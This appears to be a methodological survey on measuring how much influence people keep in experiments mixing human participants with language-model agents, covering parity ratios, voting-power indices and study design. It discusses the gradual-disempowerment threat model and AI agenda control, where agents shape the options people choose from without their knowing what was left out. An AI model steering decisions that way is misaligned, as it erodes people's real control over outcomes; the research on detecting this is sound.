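# Measuring the loss of human influence in experiments that mix people with language-model agents

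## Human influence, and why people are put into simulations with AI agents

A mixed simulation is an experiment in which human participants and AI agents act in the same environment and affect each other's outcomes. The environment can be a market, a negotiation, a road network or a committee. Researchers choose how many people and how many agents take part, run the simulation, and record what the group does. They can sometimes work out from those records how much influence the people had.

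Suppose a committee of six residents and three AI agents divides $90,000 among neighbourhood projects. Any member can propose a project, five of the nine votes approve it, and the proposer then manages its money. Formally, the residents are in charge. They can pass a project over the objections of all three agents, while the agents need at least two residents to pass anything. But the agents might propose most of the projects, or argue so fluently that residents usually vote as they suggest, and the minutes would still show a human majority behind every decision. How would anyone know whether the residents still control what the committee decides?

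The language-model agents in these experiments are programs in which a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) reads the state of a game or task and chooses actions or messages. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* calls the model the program's "executive center", which determines how the program makes decisions, when it repeats a step and which path it takes next.

Such an agent can be simple. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) used a commuting game with two identical roads, each of which slows as more players take it. Each agent was a separate call to a GPT model. The prompt gave the rules, a mild personal sensitivity to time, the agent's own road and travel time on the previous five days, and any public traffic message for the day. The model then chose a road. In 24 rooms of 20 players each,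 5, 10 or 15 of the players were agents and the rest were people.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

Much of the interest in measuring human influence comes from the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in more and more roles, even without a sudden takeover.

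"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that institutions serve people partly because people deliberately influence them, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, but mostly because institutions depend on people. Firms need workers, so money flows to households, which spend it on things they want. Labour has taken about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. States need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, all of whom can withhold their cooperation. Ideas also need people to hold and spread them, and customs that ruined the communities practising them tended to disappear along with those communities.

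Firms and states depend less on people when machines can do the same work better or more cheaply. A firm that replaces its workers stops paying them wages. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens educated, productive or content. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on oil revenue or similar income and so need their citizens less; citizens take less part in politics where governments do not tax them. Automating the police and army would also remove the officers who might refuse an order.

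People can lose influence to AI systems even if those systems don't want power. A company that insists on close human oversight falls behind a rival that does not, and states face the same pressure from other states. Each decision to replace people with AI can make sense to whoever makes it, and each system can do exactly what its owner asked. Where markets or governments already reward outcomes that are bad for people, capable AI systems may also pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.

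The losses then spread from one domain to another. Suppose a government taxes AI firms and pays everyone an income. Households stay solvent, but citizens now depend on a state that no longer depends on them, so a policy that helps them economically has weakened their political influence. In the end state Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" and may be unable to secure basic necessities.

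The argument for gradual disempowerment is a chain of conditional claims that rests on economic reasoning and historical analogy. The version that appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, is labelled a position paper in its title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Critics dispute several of the claims, for instance because they expect total wealth to grow faster than the human share of it shrinks. A laboratory game can test only some of these claims. It has no tax base or army, but it can show what happens to people's influence over a shared outcome when some of the players are AI agents.

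### Society-wide indicators and their limits

Kulveit and colleagues also propose indicators for detecting the process in each domain. For the economy, they suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also track the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, how much those systems spend without supervision, and how wealth is distributed between AI-heavy and human-centred industries.

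Their cultural indicators include the share of widely consumed content made by people rather than AI systems, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI have become. They also want tests of how well models can move people emotionally, write persuasively or devise new ideologies. In politics, they would track the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether a person can still understand the law, and the role of AI in legal processes, policy and security forces. They would also track how far traditional democratic mechanisms still change what happens, which is probably the hardest of the political indicators to measure. A public dashboard, *Tracking AI Influence*, now gathers similar figures.

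Many of these figures measure where AI is used, not who has lost influence. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, argues for example that if everyone has AI write their code, they have not necessarily lost anything important, and many will see it as a gain. The post suggests supplementing adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews with the people concerned.

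Causes are also hard to establish, because nobody can randomly assign some countries to automate their civil services and hold others back for comparison. If the human share of published writing falls over five years while incomes, laws and reading habits change too, the trend alone cannot show what caused the fall. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large-scale study of real conversations with AI assistants, had the same difficulty even though it was limited to individual users, the part the researchers could study. It found that the potential for disempowerment became more common over time in user feedback data, but could not identify the cause.

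Experiments give up realism to make controlled comparisons. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain that people's institutional roles, prior relationships and past communication confound results in field settings. So they had anonymous participants, paired at random over 40 rounds, describe the same abstract shape, and they varied the agents' share of the group in steps from none to 75%. Differences between those groups therefore have far fewer possible explanations than differences between countries.

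Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote the original paper, called for better indicators and for simulations of many interacting agents in *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (2025). Simulations populated only by agents can show how ideas spread among machines, but not how much influence people keep.

### Human share, seat share and the parity ratio

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study for the research institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) observe that no widely accepted metric exists for the erosion of human decision-making. For a single group, though, some simple fractions can measure it reasonably well.

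The human share is the fraction of something attributable to the human participants. Their share of decisions is the fraction of the group's choices that they determined. Their share of resources is the fraction of the money, goods or points that they control when the game ends. Their share of the agenda is the fraction of the options under discussion that came from them. Full agenda control is broader and includes the power to decide which options the group considers, in what order and in what words.

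A human share means little without the number of people in the room. The seat share is the fraction of participants who are human (or, where stated, who are agents). Dividing one by the other gives the parity ratio:

parity ratio = human share ÷ human seat share

A value of 1 means that influence is proportional to numbers. Residents hold six of the nine seats on the budget committee, a seat share of 67%. Suppose the members listed 20 projects, and residents proposed 8 of them. In ten votes, most residents wanted one result and most agents wanted the other, and the residents' side won eight. The projects that residents proposed, and therefore manage, received $45,000 of the $90,000.

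| What the minutes record | Human share | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda: 8 of 20 projects came from residents | 40% | 0.60 |
| Decisions: residents won 8 of 10 disagreements | 80% | 1.20 |
| Resources: residents manage $45,000 of $90,000 | 50% | 0.75 |

The residents win most of the arguments, but the agents largely wrote the list they argue over, and the residents end up managing less money than one would expect from their numbers. Counting only votes would miss this and make the residents appear to dominate.

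Most of the difficulty is in defining "attributable"; once that term is defined, the fractions are easy to compute. Under the vote count above, a win counts as the residents' even if an agent talked them into their position the day before. A delegate, meaning an agent that acts for a particular person, raises a different problem, because the money it wins may belong to that person even though she chose none of its moves.

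Real data can give similar figures. In groups where agents held 33.3% of the seats, the same proportion as on the committee, Chen and colleagues found that agents contributed 60.7% of the words in the final shared descriptions. If people are credited with all the other words, their share is 39.3% and their parity ratio is about 0.59. The researchers measured the origin of vocabulary in a game about describing a shape, so treating the result as a measure of influence is an additional assumption. They do not report the parity ratio, which is calculated here from their figure.

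The maximum parity ratio depends on people's share of the seats. It is 1.5 when people hold six of nine seats and 4 when they hold a quarter of them. Even in an ordinary group, some subsets of members would have a ratio above or below 1, because a few people do most of the talking in many committees. An all-human baseline, the same game with people in every seat, shows how uneven influence is without agents.

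A more serious problem is that the parity ratio can stay at 1 while people lose influence. If three more agents join the committee and influence stays proportional to seats, the residents' share falls from 67% to 50% but the ratio doesn't change. Moon and Boudreaux distinguish three ways in which AI can reduce collective human agency. In the first two, people leave the deciding group or AI systems join it. Both changes lower the human share, but the parity ratio is designed not to reflect them. The third is agenda control, which can leave both the seats and the votes unchanged.

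### Influence, welfare and formal authority

In the milder form of their scenario, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth or even grow richer through investments or government payments, while their part in economic decisions shrinks. In the harsher form, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks prosperous. An indicator based on living standards would detect absolute disempowerment but could miss relative disempowerment.

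The commuting game shows how much the two measures can differ. In rooms with 15 agents and 5 people, Ezaki and colleagues found that the average journey took 80 minutes for agents and 44 for people. A road in their game takes 20 minutes plus 80 times the fraction of players on it, so if all the agents took one road and all the people took the other, the times would be 80 and 40. The rooms came close to that split. People were clearly better off because they took the road that the agents avoided. The study measured journeys and road choices, so any statement about influence is an inference, but plausibly the agents' behaviour set the traffic pattern and the people benefited by adapting to it.

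Formal authority can also part company with influence, and economists had a model of this long before language models. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model a superior has the right to choose a project and a subordinate recommends one. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite, worth B to her. If she is not and he is, she approves his favourite, because choosing blindly would be worse. That project brings her αB on average, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely their interests agree. Her expected payoff, with g(E) as the cost of informing herself, is

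E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

If E = 0.2 and e = 0.9, the superior holds all of the formal authority but makes a real choice in only 20% of cases. She rubber-stamps the subordinate's recommendation in another 72%, and in the remaining 8% neither of them knows enough and nothing happens. If α is also 0.9, she expects about 0.85B before costs, more than four times the 0.2B she would expect from the same effort with no subordinate to advise her. A person who approves a language-model agent's recommendations is in roughly the same position.

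Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency shift real authority towards the subordinate. Boudreaux lists similar warning signs in an interview, RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026): how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the system handles. The override rate is ambiguous on its own because people seldom reject good advice. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests the sharper test of sending human overseers examples they ought to flag and seeing whether they do.

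That test works only on options that reach a person. Under agenda control, as RAND describes it, the AI casts no vote but shapes the options people choose from, and they may never learn what it left out.

People can hand work to an agent without losing influence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence, but they reserve the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases where people have also lost any realistic means of regaining it. If residents let the agents draft the project list for one meeting and can take the job back at the next, they have delegated it. To distinguish delegation from a loss of influence, a researcher would have to let the residents try to take the job back.

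## Designing the experiment: roles, proportions and comparison groups

To run the budget committee as an experiment, a researcher would have to recruit and pay residents and keep the whole group online at the same time. Having language models play the residents too would be far cheaper, but models do not reliably predict what people would have done.

### Why models cannot stand in for people

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared people and large language models (LLMs) in a laboratory market well known for producing price bubbles. Each trader began with 100 units of cash and four shares. Each period, cash earned 5% interest and each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability. After 30 periods, the experimenters bought back every share for 14. The average dividend is 0.7, so a share is worth 0.7 ÷ 0.05 = 14 throughout, and a price well above 14 is a bubble.

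Nineteen of the markets contained only people, while others contained 20 copies of a single model. The average price in the human markets was typically about 21 units away from the share's value of 14. Traders running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o kept the price within about 1 unit of that value. (Both figures are square roots of the mean squared errors that Henning and colleagues report.) The models also traded more alike than people did.

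Prices were less stable with some models. Grok-2 produced a bubble and a crash, and GPT-3.5 pushed the price steadily upwards. When all six models traded in the same market, one run in three produced a bubble.

Those models are now old, but newer ones vary just as much. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) had 15 models play a different market game, in which six players forecast a price that depends on their average forecast. Human groups had formed bubbles in five of six runs. Five of the models formed bubbles, three priced the asset at or very near its fundamental value, and seven did neither. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) adapted Henning's market for 14 models. The average price across the models rose above 14 and then fell back, much as prices do among people. But Llama 3.1 70B produced severe bubbles, while the newer Llama 3.3 70B kept the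 share almost exactly at a price of 14. A researcher using models as participants could get either result, depending on the version chosen.

Researchers could correct for models' errors if these always had the same direction and size. In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo (2026) reviewed fifteen comparisons, largely from their abstracts, and found that models were mostly fairer, more cooperative or closer to textbook predictions than people. Teo could seldom extract the size of the difference. One exception to the direction appears in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), where models' markets settled on the competitive price less well than human markets do in double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both name prices.

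### Mixed groups and parallel groups

An experiment that recruits hundreds of people is not necessarily a mixed simulation. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 216 people bargained over coloured chips in groups of three people. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player had a private value for every other colour, drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00. Someone who valued blue chips at $0.20 could therefore profit by selling them to someone who valued them at $0.90. Players took turns proposing swaps, with nine proposals per game. Each group played two games, for a total of 144.

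The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with language models in every seat, so no person ever bargained with a model. In the version with three colours, people captured 59% of the largest possible joint gain and GPT-4o captured 62%, but they proposed different kinds of trades. People tended to propose swaps of roughly equal numbers of chips. The models often offered more chips than they asked for, and other models usually accepted.

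Because the starting positions were identical, these games show how people and models differ when each plays among its own kind. They can't show who would have come out ahead in a mixed game. A person facing GPT-4o might have accepted one generous offer after another and finished far ahead, or might have distrusted them. Qian and colleagues suggest that people who recognise a generous model may bargain harder, which their design could not test. Nor can anyone calculate a meaningful human share from parallel groups, since people won everything in one set of games and were absent from the other. (Project Deal, a market in which agents traded for people, also used parallel runs.)

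The commuting game shows how badly parallel groups can predict a mixed one. Each day a message named the road that had been emptier the day before and warned that other drivers might switch to it. In all-human rooms, people took the named road 51% of the time. In all-agent groups, the agents took it 3% of the time. If ten people and ten agents kept those habits in a shared room, 27% of the players would take the named road, which is 0.23 short of an even split. Ezaki and colleagues made this calculation for each composition and compared it with what happened:

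| Agents among 20 players | Imbalance predicted from separate groups | Imbalance observed | How often people took the named road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 65% |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 83% |
| 15 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 91% |

The prediction failed because people changed their behaviour once they shared the roads with agents. Agents also adapt to the other participants. In the forecasting game, Saxena and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash always forecast exactly the fundamental value when it played with copies of itself, but followed the price trend when the other five players were copies of Qwen3-14B, a model that forms bubbles.

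A study of human influence needs mixed groups and an all-human baseline, preferably drawn from the same pool of people over the same weeks. Ezaki and colleagues ran their all-human rooms at a different time from their mixed ones, so some of the difference between the two could come from who signed up. Agent-only groups are a cheap third arm that shows what the agents do when there are no people to respond to.

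### The agent's role and its share of the seats

An agent can enter a group in several roles, and each calls for a different comparison. On the budget committee they would look like this:

| Role | What the agent does | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | Holds a seat, proposes projects and votes for itself | A person in that seat |
| Delegate | Proposes and votes for a particular resident | The same resident acting for herself |
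| Adviser | Recommends a vote to a resident, who then decides | The resident deciding without advice, or with a human adviser |
| Facilitator | Chairs the meeting, summarises the discussion and orders the options | A human chair, or no chair |

The parity ratio works most naturally for rivals, because they occupy seats and advisers and facilitators do not. If all nine members are residents and an agent advises them, people hold 100% of the seats and cast 100% of the votes, so the ratio is 1 even if they follow every recommendation. The researcher has to compare what people choose with and without the agent instead. For delegates, the ratio depends on whether their seats count as the agents' or the residents'. If agents act for three of nine residents, the human seat share is 67% under the first rule and 100% under the second. It is safest to choose the rule before seeing the data.

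The number of agents is a separate choice, and adding agents also changes the size of the group. Suppose a researcher adds three agents to a committee of six residents. A majority now takes five votes instead of four, an equal share of the $90,000 falls from $15,000 to $10,000, and three more members compete for speaking time. Any of these changes might reduce the residents' influence, and adding three people would have much the same effect. Replacing three residents with agents on a nine-member committee keeps the committee's size, the number of votes needed for a majority and the budget per member constant. Ezaki and colleagues used replacement in the commuting game, as did Chen and colleagues in the shape-description game.

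Testing several proportions also reduces the risk of being misled by a single one. In the commuting game, people and agents both averaged about 61 minutes when agents held 5 of the 20 seats. Testing only that proportion would have shown no difference in travel time, while testing only rooms with 15 agents would have suggested that people always do much better.

Researchers should randomly assign each group its mix of humans and agents. In the commuting study, the mix was associated with the order in which participants were recruited, and people who join early may differ from those who join late. Ezaki and colleagues recommend waiting until participants are ready, then allocating them at random, and repeating this on different days.

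### What participants know about the agents

People may respond to how an agent plays, or simply to knowing that it is an agent. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 3,552 participants in total, using five two-player games of trust, fairness, cooperation and coordination. In some cases ChatGPT decided for one of the two players, who still received the money. An index of how far people's choices raised payoffs was 0.69 when they faced a person's decision and 0.65 when they faced ChatGPT's. In the trust game, 74% trusted a person and 62% trusted ChatGPT.

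The fall disappeared, with the index at 0.71, when people knew that ChatGPT might be deciding but did not know whether it was. When ChatGPT's role was disclosed, each participant stated two choices, one in case a human decided and one in case ChatGPT did. Asking for both choices together may have exaggerated the difference between them.

People's expectations about agents can change how they play, even when those expectations are wrong. In a guessing game, each of three players picks a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Players who expect their opponents to reason carefully should guess low, because each further step of reasoning pushes the target towards zero. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) found that 72 students guessed 29 on average against other students and 23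 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who guessed zero rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. But both models had guessed 50, so any number below 50 would have beaten them.

The students always played the human version first, and might have guessed lower the second time because they had thought about the game for longer. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the one session that opened with the human version, the gap in average guesses shrank from 6 points to about 4 and was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that people reason differently against models is therefore only suggestive.

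*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) isolated the effect of the AI label by using only human players. Three people divided 12 points, any two could make a deal, and the screen described each opponent as human or AI. Among 2,234 participants from 776 groups, players shown as AI earned about 18% less per round in mixed groups. They were left out of deals slightly more often, but most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined. Describing the AI as a person's delegate changed the gap little, although the data cannot rule out a small effect.

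A label can thus distort a measure of human influence. Suppose three people play, two labelled human and one labelled AI, and each earns the average for their label. The two labelled human would receive 71% of the money with 67% of the seats, a parity ratio of 1.06. In a real mixed group, the same prejudice would make people look more influential than their bargaining skill alone would.

Labels do not always matter this much. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) grouped three people with one simple scripted program, labelled on screen as either a person or an AI. Each player had 100 tokens per round and chose how many to contribute to a common pot. The 236 participants contributed similar amounts under both labels, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 5 tokens. Participants saw only the group's total contribution,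 so they could not tell what the supposed AI had contributed, or reward or punish it alone, whereas players in the bargaining game could direct an offer at one opponent. That may explain the different results, but none of the experiments here varied the feedback to test this.

Comparing only cooperation rates can miss differences in how people behave with human and AI partners. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. It reports that people who could exchange messages cooperated with an AI at least as much as with a person. But the most common strategy against a person was to copy the partner's last move, which 40% of players did, while nobody used that strategy against the AI and 40% cooperated with it unconditionally.

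An experiment can separate the two influences by varying the label and the player independently, so that some people meet an agent presented as a person and others meet a person presented as an AI. This requires deception, which doesn't always work: 9.2% of participants in the bargaining game and 18.6% in the common-pot game reported doubts afterwards. A researcher can avoid deception by telling everyone truthfully that some players may be agents, as Ezaki and colleagues did, but people then have to guess what proportion are. Their guesses averaged 63%, 67% and 69% in rooms where the true figures were 25%, 50% and 75%. Asking participants what they believed takes one question and lets researchers analyse the results by belief as well as by treatment.

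### The group as the unit of analysis

If one agent makes a persuasive case for a new playground, several residents may change their votes at once. Those votes share a cause, so they are not separate pieces of evidence about how persuasive agents are. The same applies to traders who see the same price or drivers who meet the same traffic. Treating such responses as independent makes a study look more precise than it is.

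The loss of precision is easy to calculate. Suppose each of m people in a group has an outcome with variance σ², and any two of them have outcomes with correlation r. The variance of their total is then

mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ²

where the second term comes from the pairs. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

If people were independent, the variance would be σ²/m. The expression in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance. Dividing the number of people by the design effect gives the number of independent people who would provide the same precision.

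If an experiment has 240 people in ten groups of 24, with a within-group correlation (r) of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 23 × 0.2 = 5.6 and the effective sample size is 240 ÷ 5.6, or about 43. With the same 240 people in 80 groups of three, the design effect would be 1.4 and the effective sample size about 171. Adding people to each group helps little, because at this correlation a group of any size provides at most as much information as 1/r, or five, independent people. Ten groups therefore can't provide more than 50 people's worth. In a mixed group, the group size m counts only the people whose outcomes enter the analysis, not the agents.

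The human share limits the sample size even more, because each group produces only one value of it. Ten groups give ten values no matter how many people are in them, and if half the groups are all-human, the comparison is five against five. The researcher should therefore assign treatments to whole groups and plan the sample size as a number of groups.

In the commuting study, the strength of the evidence depended on how many blocks counted as independent. The 24 mixed rooms formed eight blocks, each with one room of every composition, and in all eight the traffic became more unbalanced as the number of agents rose. If agents had no effect, each block would be equally likely to show the opposite trend, and the probability of all eight showing the predicted one would be 1 in 2⁸, or 0.4%. But some blocks shared a recruitment period. When Ezaki and colleagues counted those blocks as one unit,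 the probability rose to 6% under one grouping and 25% under another. Because every block still showed the predicted trend, these were the lowest values possible with so few independent units.

When planning their study, Godazgar and colleagues calculated that 2,000 people would make about 666 groups of three, enough for a 90% chance of detecting a small effect. They treated the group as the independent unit throughout. Mutzner and colleagues describe their study as having about 40 independent observations in each of its six conditions, but they are counting people. With three people to a group, each condition had only about 13 groups.

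One person dropping out can also cause others in the group to leave. In the bargaining game, 233 people left during the ten rounds, 149 of them because someone else in their group had dropped out. Dropouts would bias the results if, say, people who dislike AI were more likely to abandon groups that contained it. Godazgar and colleagues report dropouts for all conditions together, so readers cannot check whether the labels affected who stayed. Replacing a dropout with an agent would keep the game going but would change the proportion being studied.

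### Payment, speed and records

People need a reason to care about the outcome. Qian, Zhu and colleagues paid each participant $4 plus their gains from one of their two games, chosen at random, for an average of $12.24. Players did not know which game would count, so they had reason to take both seriously. Agents receive no pay. Their instructions take the place of an incentive and can therefore shape the result. All the prompts in the commuting game told agents to consider how others might react, which Ezaki and colleagues acknowledge may have encouraged the second-guessing that led agents to choose the crowded road.

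The researcher must also decide who receives an agent's winnings. In the PNAS Nexus experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, a real person received them. If no one receives them, a participant who gives an agent a fair share gives up money without benefiting anyone, and a high human share may show only that participants noticed this.

Speed can give agents influence for reasons unrelated to the quality of their ideas. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes a free Google platform for running live experiments with people and agents. As models became faster, agents replied so quickly that they dominated group chats, so the developers added an adjustable words-per-minute limit to imitate human typing. Trading systems can create a similar advantage. The prediction markets in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), which included human-only, mixed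 and agent-only versions, processed every software agent's trade before any person's, so a measure of who moved the price would partly reflect the trading order. Auctions raise the same problem when an earlier bid has an advantage.

An agent's exact model and settings are part of the treatment. A paper that named only the model family would leave others unable to repeat the experiment. Ezaki and colleagues recorded the dated version of their GPT model, and their results also varied with its reasoning setting. In all-agent groups that received the warning, the average journey took about 92 minutes with reasoning switched off, 70 with a low level of reasoning and 75 with a medium level. Each setting also needs more than one run, because the same setup can produce different outcomes. Saxena and colleagues put the same six models into the same market 50 times, and a bubble formed in about half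 the runs.

The records should let researchers work out who influenced what. Measuring influence over the agenda requires a record of every proposal, including those that failed, with its author and the time it appeared, as well as the final votes and balances. Godazgar and colleagues saved every move with a timestamp, which let them reconstruct opening offers and see who had joined each deal first. However, each participant's own device calculated the falling value of the points, and the researchers had to discard 133 rounds of play because some clocks were slow. A single clock on the server would have prevented this.

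Deliberate Lab handles much of this work without programming. An agent can join as a participant or as a mediator, the platform's term for a facilitator. The researcher can watch for people who have gone quiet, replace them and calculate payments, then export the experiment's settings, activity logs and chat transcripts. In the platform's first 12 months of public use, 88 experimenter accounts created 597 experiments with 9,195 participant entries, though many of the experiments were internal trials. Agents can also take the place of participants in a rehearsal, which is a reasonable use of simulated people because it tests the software rather than predicting the results. Researchers can change an agent's prompt or model during a session. This is helpful in a rehearsal, but in the experiment itself it would mean that the same group had played with two different agents.

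## Measuring the human share of decisions

Mixed simulations usually log who made each decision, so the simplest measure of the human share is the fraction of decisions that people made. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play the chip-trading game of Qian and colleagues in groups of three, with a language-model assistant that each player could use or ignore on every turn. In one version, the assistant made the move itself and the player could not veto it. Players delegated 48.5% of their offers and 26.4% of their replies to other players' offers, so the human share was 51.5% for offers and 73.6% for replies.

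In another version, the assistant advised players by drafting moves, which they could send, edit or ignore. By the same count, people made 100% of these decisions, because a person submitted every move. But players asked for a draft on 54.9% of their offers, and 70.6% of those who asked sent it unchanged. Counting who submitted each move does not distinguish players who worked out an offer themselves from players who approved the assistant's draft.

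Counting votes can mislead even when nobody takes advice. On the budget committee, residents cast six of the nine votes on every project, or 67%. If a project passes by eight votes to one, any one of its supporters could have opposed it and it would still have passed. A vote that cannot change the result has no influence, so a better measure has to count how often changing each vote would change the result.

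### Pivotal votes and voting power

A voter is pivotal when changing that voter's vote would change the outcome. If the committee approves a project by five votes to four, each of the five supporters is pivotal, but if the vote is six to three, nobody is. *Influence in Weighted Committees* (2019) describes most indices of voting power as different ways of measuring the expected sensitivity of the group's decision to one member's behaviour.

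The Banzhaf index is the fraction of all combinations of the other members' votes in which a given member is pivotal. In a group of n members,

Banzhaf index = combinations in which the member is pivotal ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹

For any member of the nine-seat committee, the other eight can vote in 2⁸ = 256 ways. The member is pivotal when exactly four of them approve, which happens in 70 of those ways, so the member's index is 70/256, or 27%. Dividing each member's index by the sum of all nine gives normalised indices that add up to 1. Each member has a ninth of the power, and three agents who vote independently have a third, the same as their share of the seats.

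The Shapley–Shubik index is based on the orders in which members could come out in favour of a project, one at a time. The pivotal member in each ordering is the one who brings the total to five votes, and a member's index is the fraction of all possible orderings in which that member is pivotal. This index also gives each of nine independent members a value of one ninth.

Voting power can differ a great deal from the number of votes someone holds. Kling, Kunegis and colleagues (2015), in *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*, give the example of three voters who hold 5, 4 and 1 votes. If a proposal needs more than half of the ten votes, it needs the support of the largest voter and either of the other two, so the voter with four votes has no more power than the voter with one.

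The same arithmetic applies to agents that vote together. Three agents that run on one model with the same instructions might always vote the same way, which would make them a single voter with three votes. This bloc is pivotal when two, three or four of the six residents approve a project. If fewer approve, the project fails however the agents vote, and if more approve, it passes anyway. The bloc is therefore pivotal in 15 + 20 + 15 = 50 of the 64 ways the six residents can vote.

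A resident is now pivotal when the bloc and one of the other five residents approve, or when the bloc objects and four of the others approve. Each case can happen in five ways, which makes ten for each resident and 60 for all six. The bloc is pivotal in 50 cases, so its normalised Banzhaf share is 50/110, or about 45%. Under the Shapley–Shubik index, the bloc is pivotal if it comes third, fourth or fifth among the seven voters, which happens in 3/7 of the orderings, or about 43%.

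If four agents form the bloc and five residents hold the other seats, the bloc is pivotal in 30 of 32 combinations and each resident is pivotal in two. The agents' normalised Banzhaf share is 30/40, or 75%, and their Shapley–Shubik share is 4/6.

| Nine-seat committee | Human seat share | Agents' Banzhaf share | Agents' Shapley–Shubik share | Human parity ratio (Banzhaf, Shapley–Shubik) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
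| Three agents voting independently | 67% | 33% | 33% | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Three agents voting as a bloc | 67% | 45% | 43% | 0.82, 0.86 |
| Four agents voting as a bloc | 56% | 75% | 67% | 0.45, 0.60 |

With four agents in the bloc, the human residents still hold most of the seats but have only a quarter to a third of the voting power. A fifth agent would give the bloc all the voting power. Residents can also lose power without losing a seat. When three independent agents start voting as a bloc, each resident's chance of casting the deciding vote falls from 27% to 16%.

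Whether the agents form a bloc depends on how they vote, not on how alike they sound in discussion. Three members voting by coin toss would all agree in a quarter of votes. Agents may agree far more often just because some projects are obviously good, so their rate of agreement is best compared with that of three residents voting on the same projects.

Residents can form blocs too. If all six always voted together, they would win every vote and the agents would have no power under either index. The human share therefore depends on how often the residents disagree with each other, which the seating plan doesn't show. Neither index accounts for who chose the projects to be voted on.

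### When the indices fit real votes

Both indices describe voting rules before anyone has voted, so they need an assumption about how people will vote. The Banzhaf index treats every combination of votes as equally likely. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) explains that the Shapley–Shubik index treats every ordering of the voters as equally likely.

The mathematician Philip Straffin restated the two assumptions as probabilities in 1977. The Banzhaf index before normalisation is a member's chance of being pivotal if each member decides by an independent coin toss. The Shapley–Shubik index is the same chance if all members share one probability of approving, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. With a shared probability, every total from zero to six approving residents is equally likely, and the bloc of three is pivotal at three of those seven totals, which gives 3/7 again.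 With coin tosses, totals near the middle are more likely, and the bloc is pivotal 78% of the time.

The choice of index matters more in larger groups. Suppose an assembly has 99 seats, needs 50 votes and has 33 agents voting as a bloc, the same proportion as before. The bloc's Shapley–Shubik share is 33/67, or 49%, while its normalised Banzhaf share is over 99%. The Banzhaf share is so high because, if the 66 residents vote by coin toss, the number of yes votes among them is almost always close enough to 33 for the bloc to decide the result.

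Researchers disagree about which index is more realistic. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) uses Shapley–Shubik because one country's support for a bill makes support from others more likely. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), which studies the International Monetary Fund, advises against Shapley–Shubik for bodies with one large member and many small ones. It cites earlier work in which the index tended to underestimate the largest member's actual influence. A committee with one bloc of agents and many separate residents fits that description, but its residents may also have similar opinions.

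Kling and colleagues tested both indices on 499,009 real votes, cast on 6,517 proposals on the online platform of Germany's Pirate Party, where members could transfer their votes to one another and a few people accumulated many. For each proposal, they calculated whether a voter held enough votes to decide the result, given how everyone else had voted, and called this potential power. Both indices underestimated it, and the Banzhaf index had the larger error.

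The indices failed partly because members approved about 71% of what they voted on, while proposals typically needed two-thirds. Many results were therefore close to the threshold, where a large voter can change the outcome. A version of the Shapley–Shubik index that accounted for members' tendency to approve fitted best.

A bloc can also be weaker when residents tend to approve projects. If each resident on the budget committee independently approved 90% of projects, the bloc of three agents would be pivotal in only 11% of votes, not 78%, because most projects would pass without it. Researchers with real ballots should use the residents' observed voting patterns.

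### Replaying a game with one player's choices replaced

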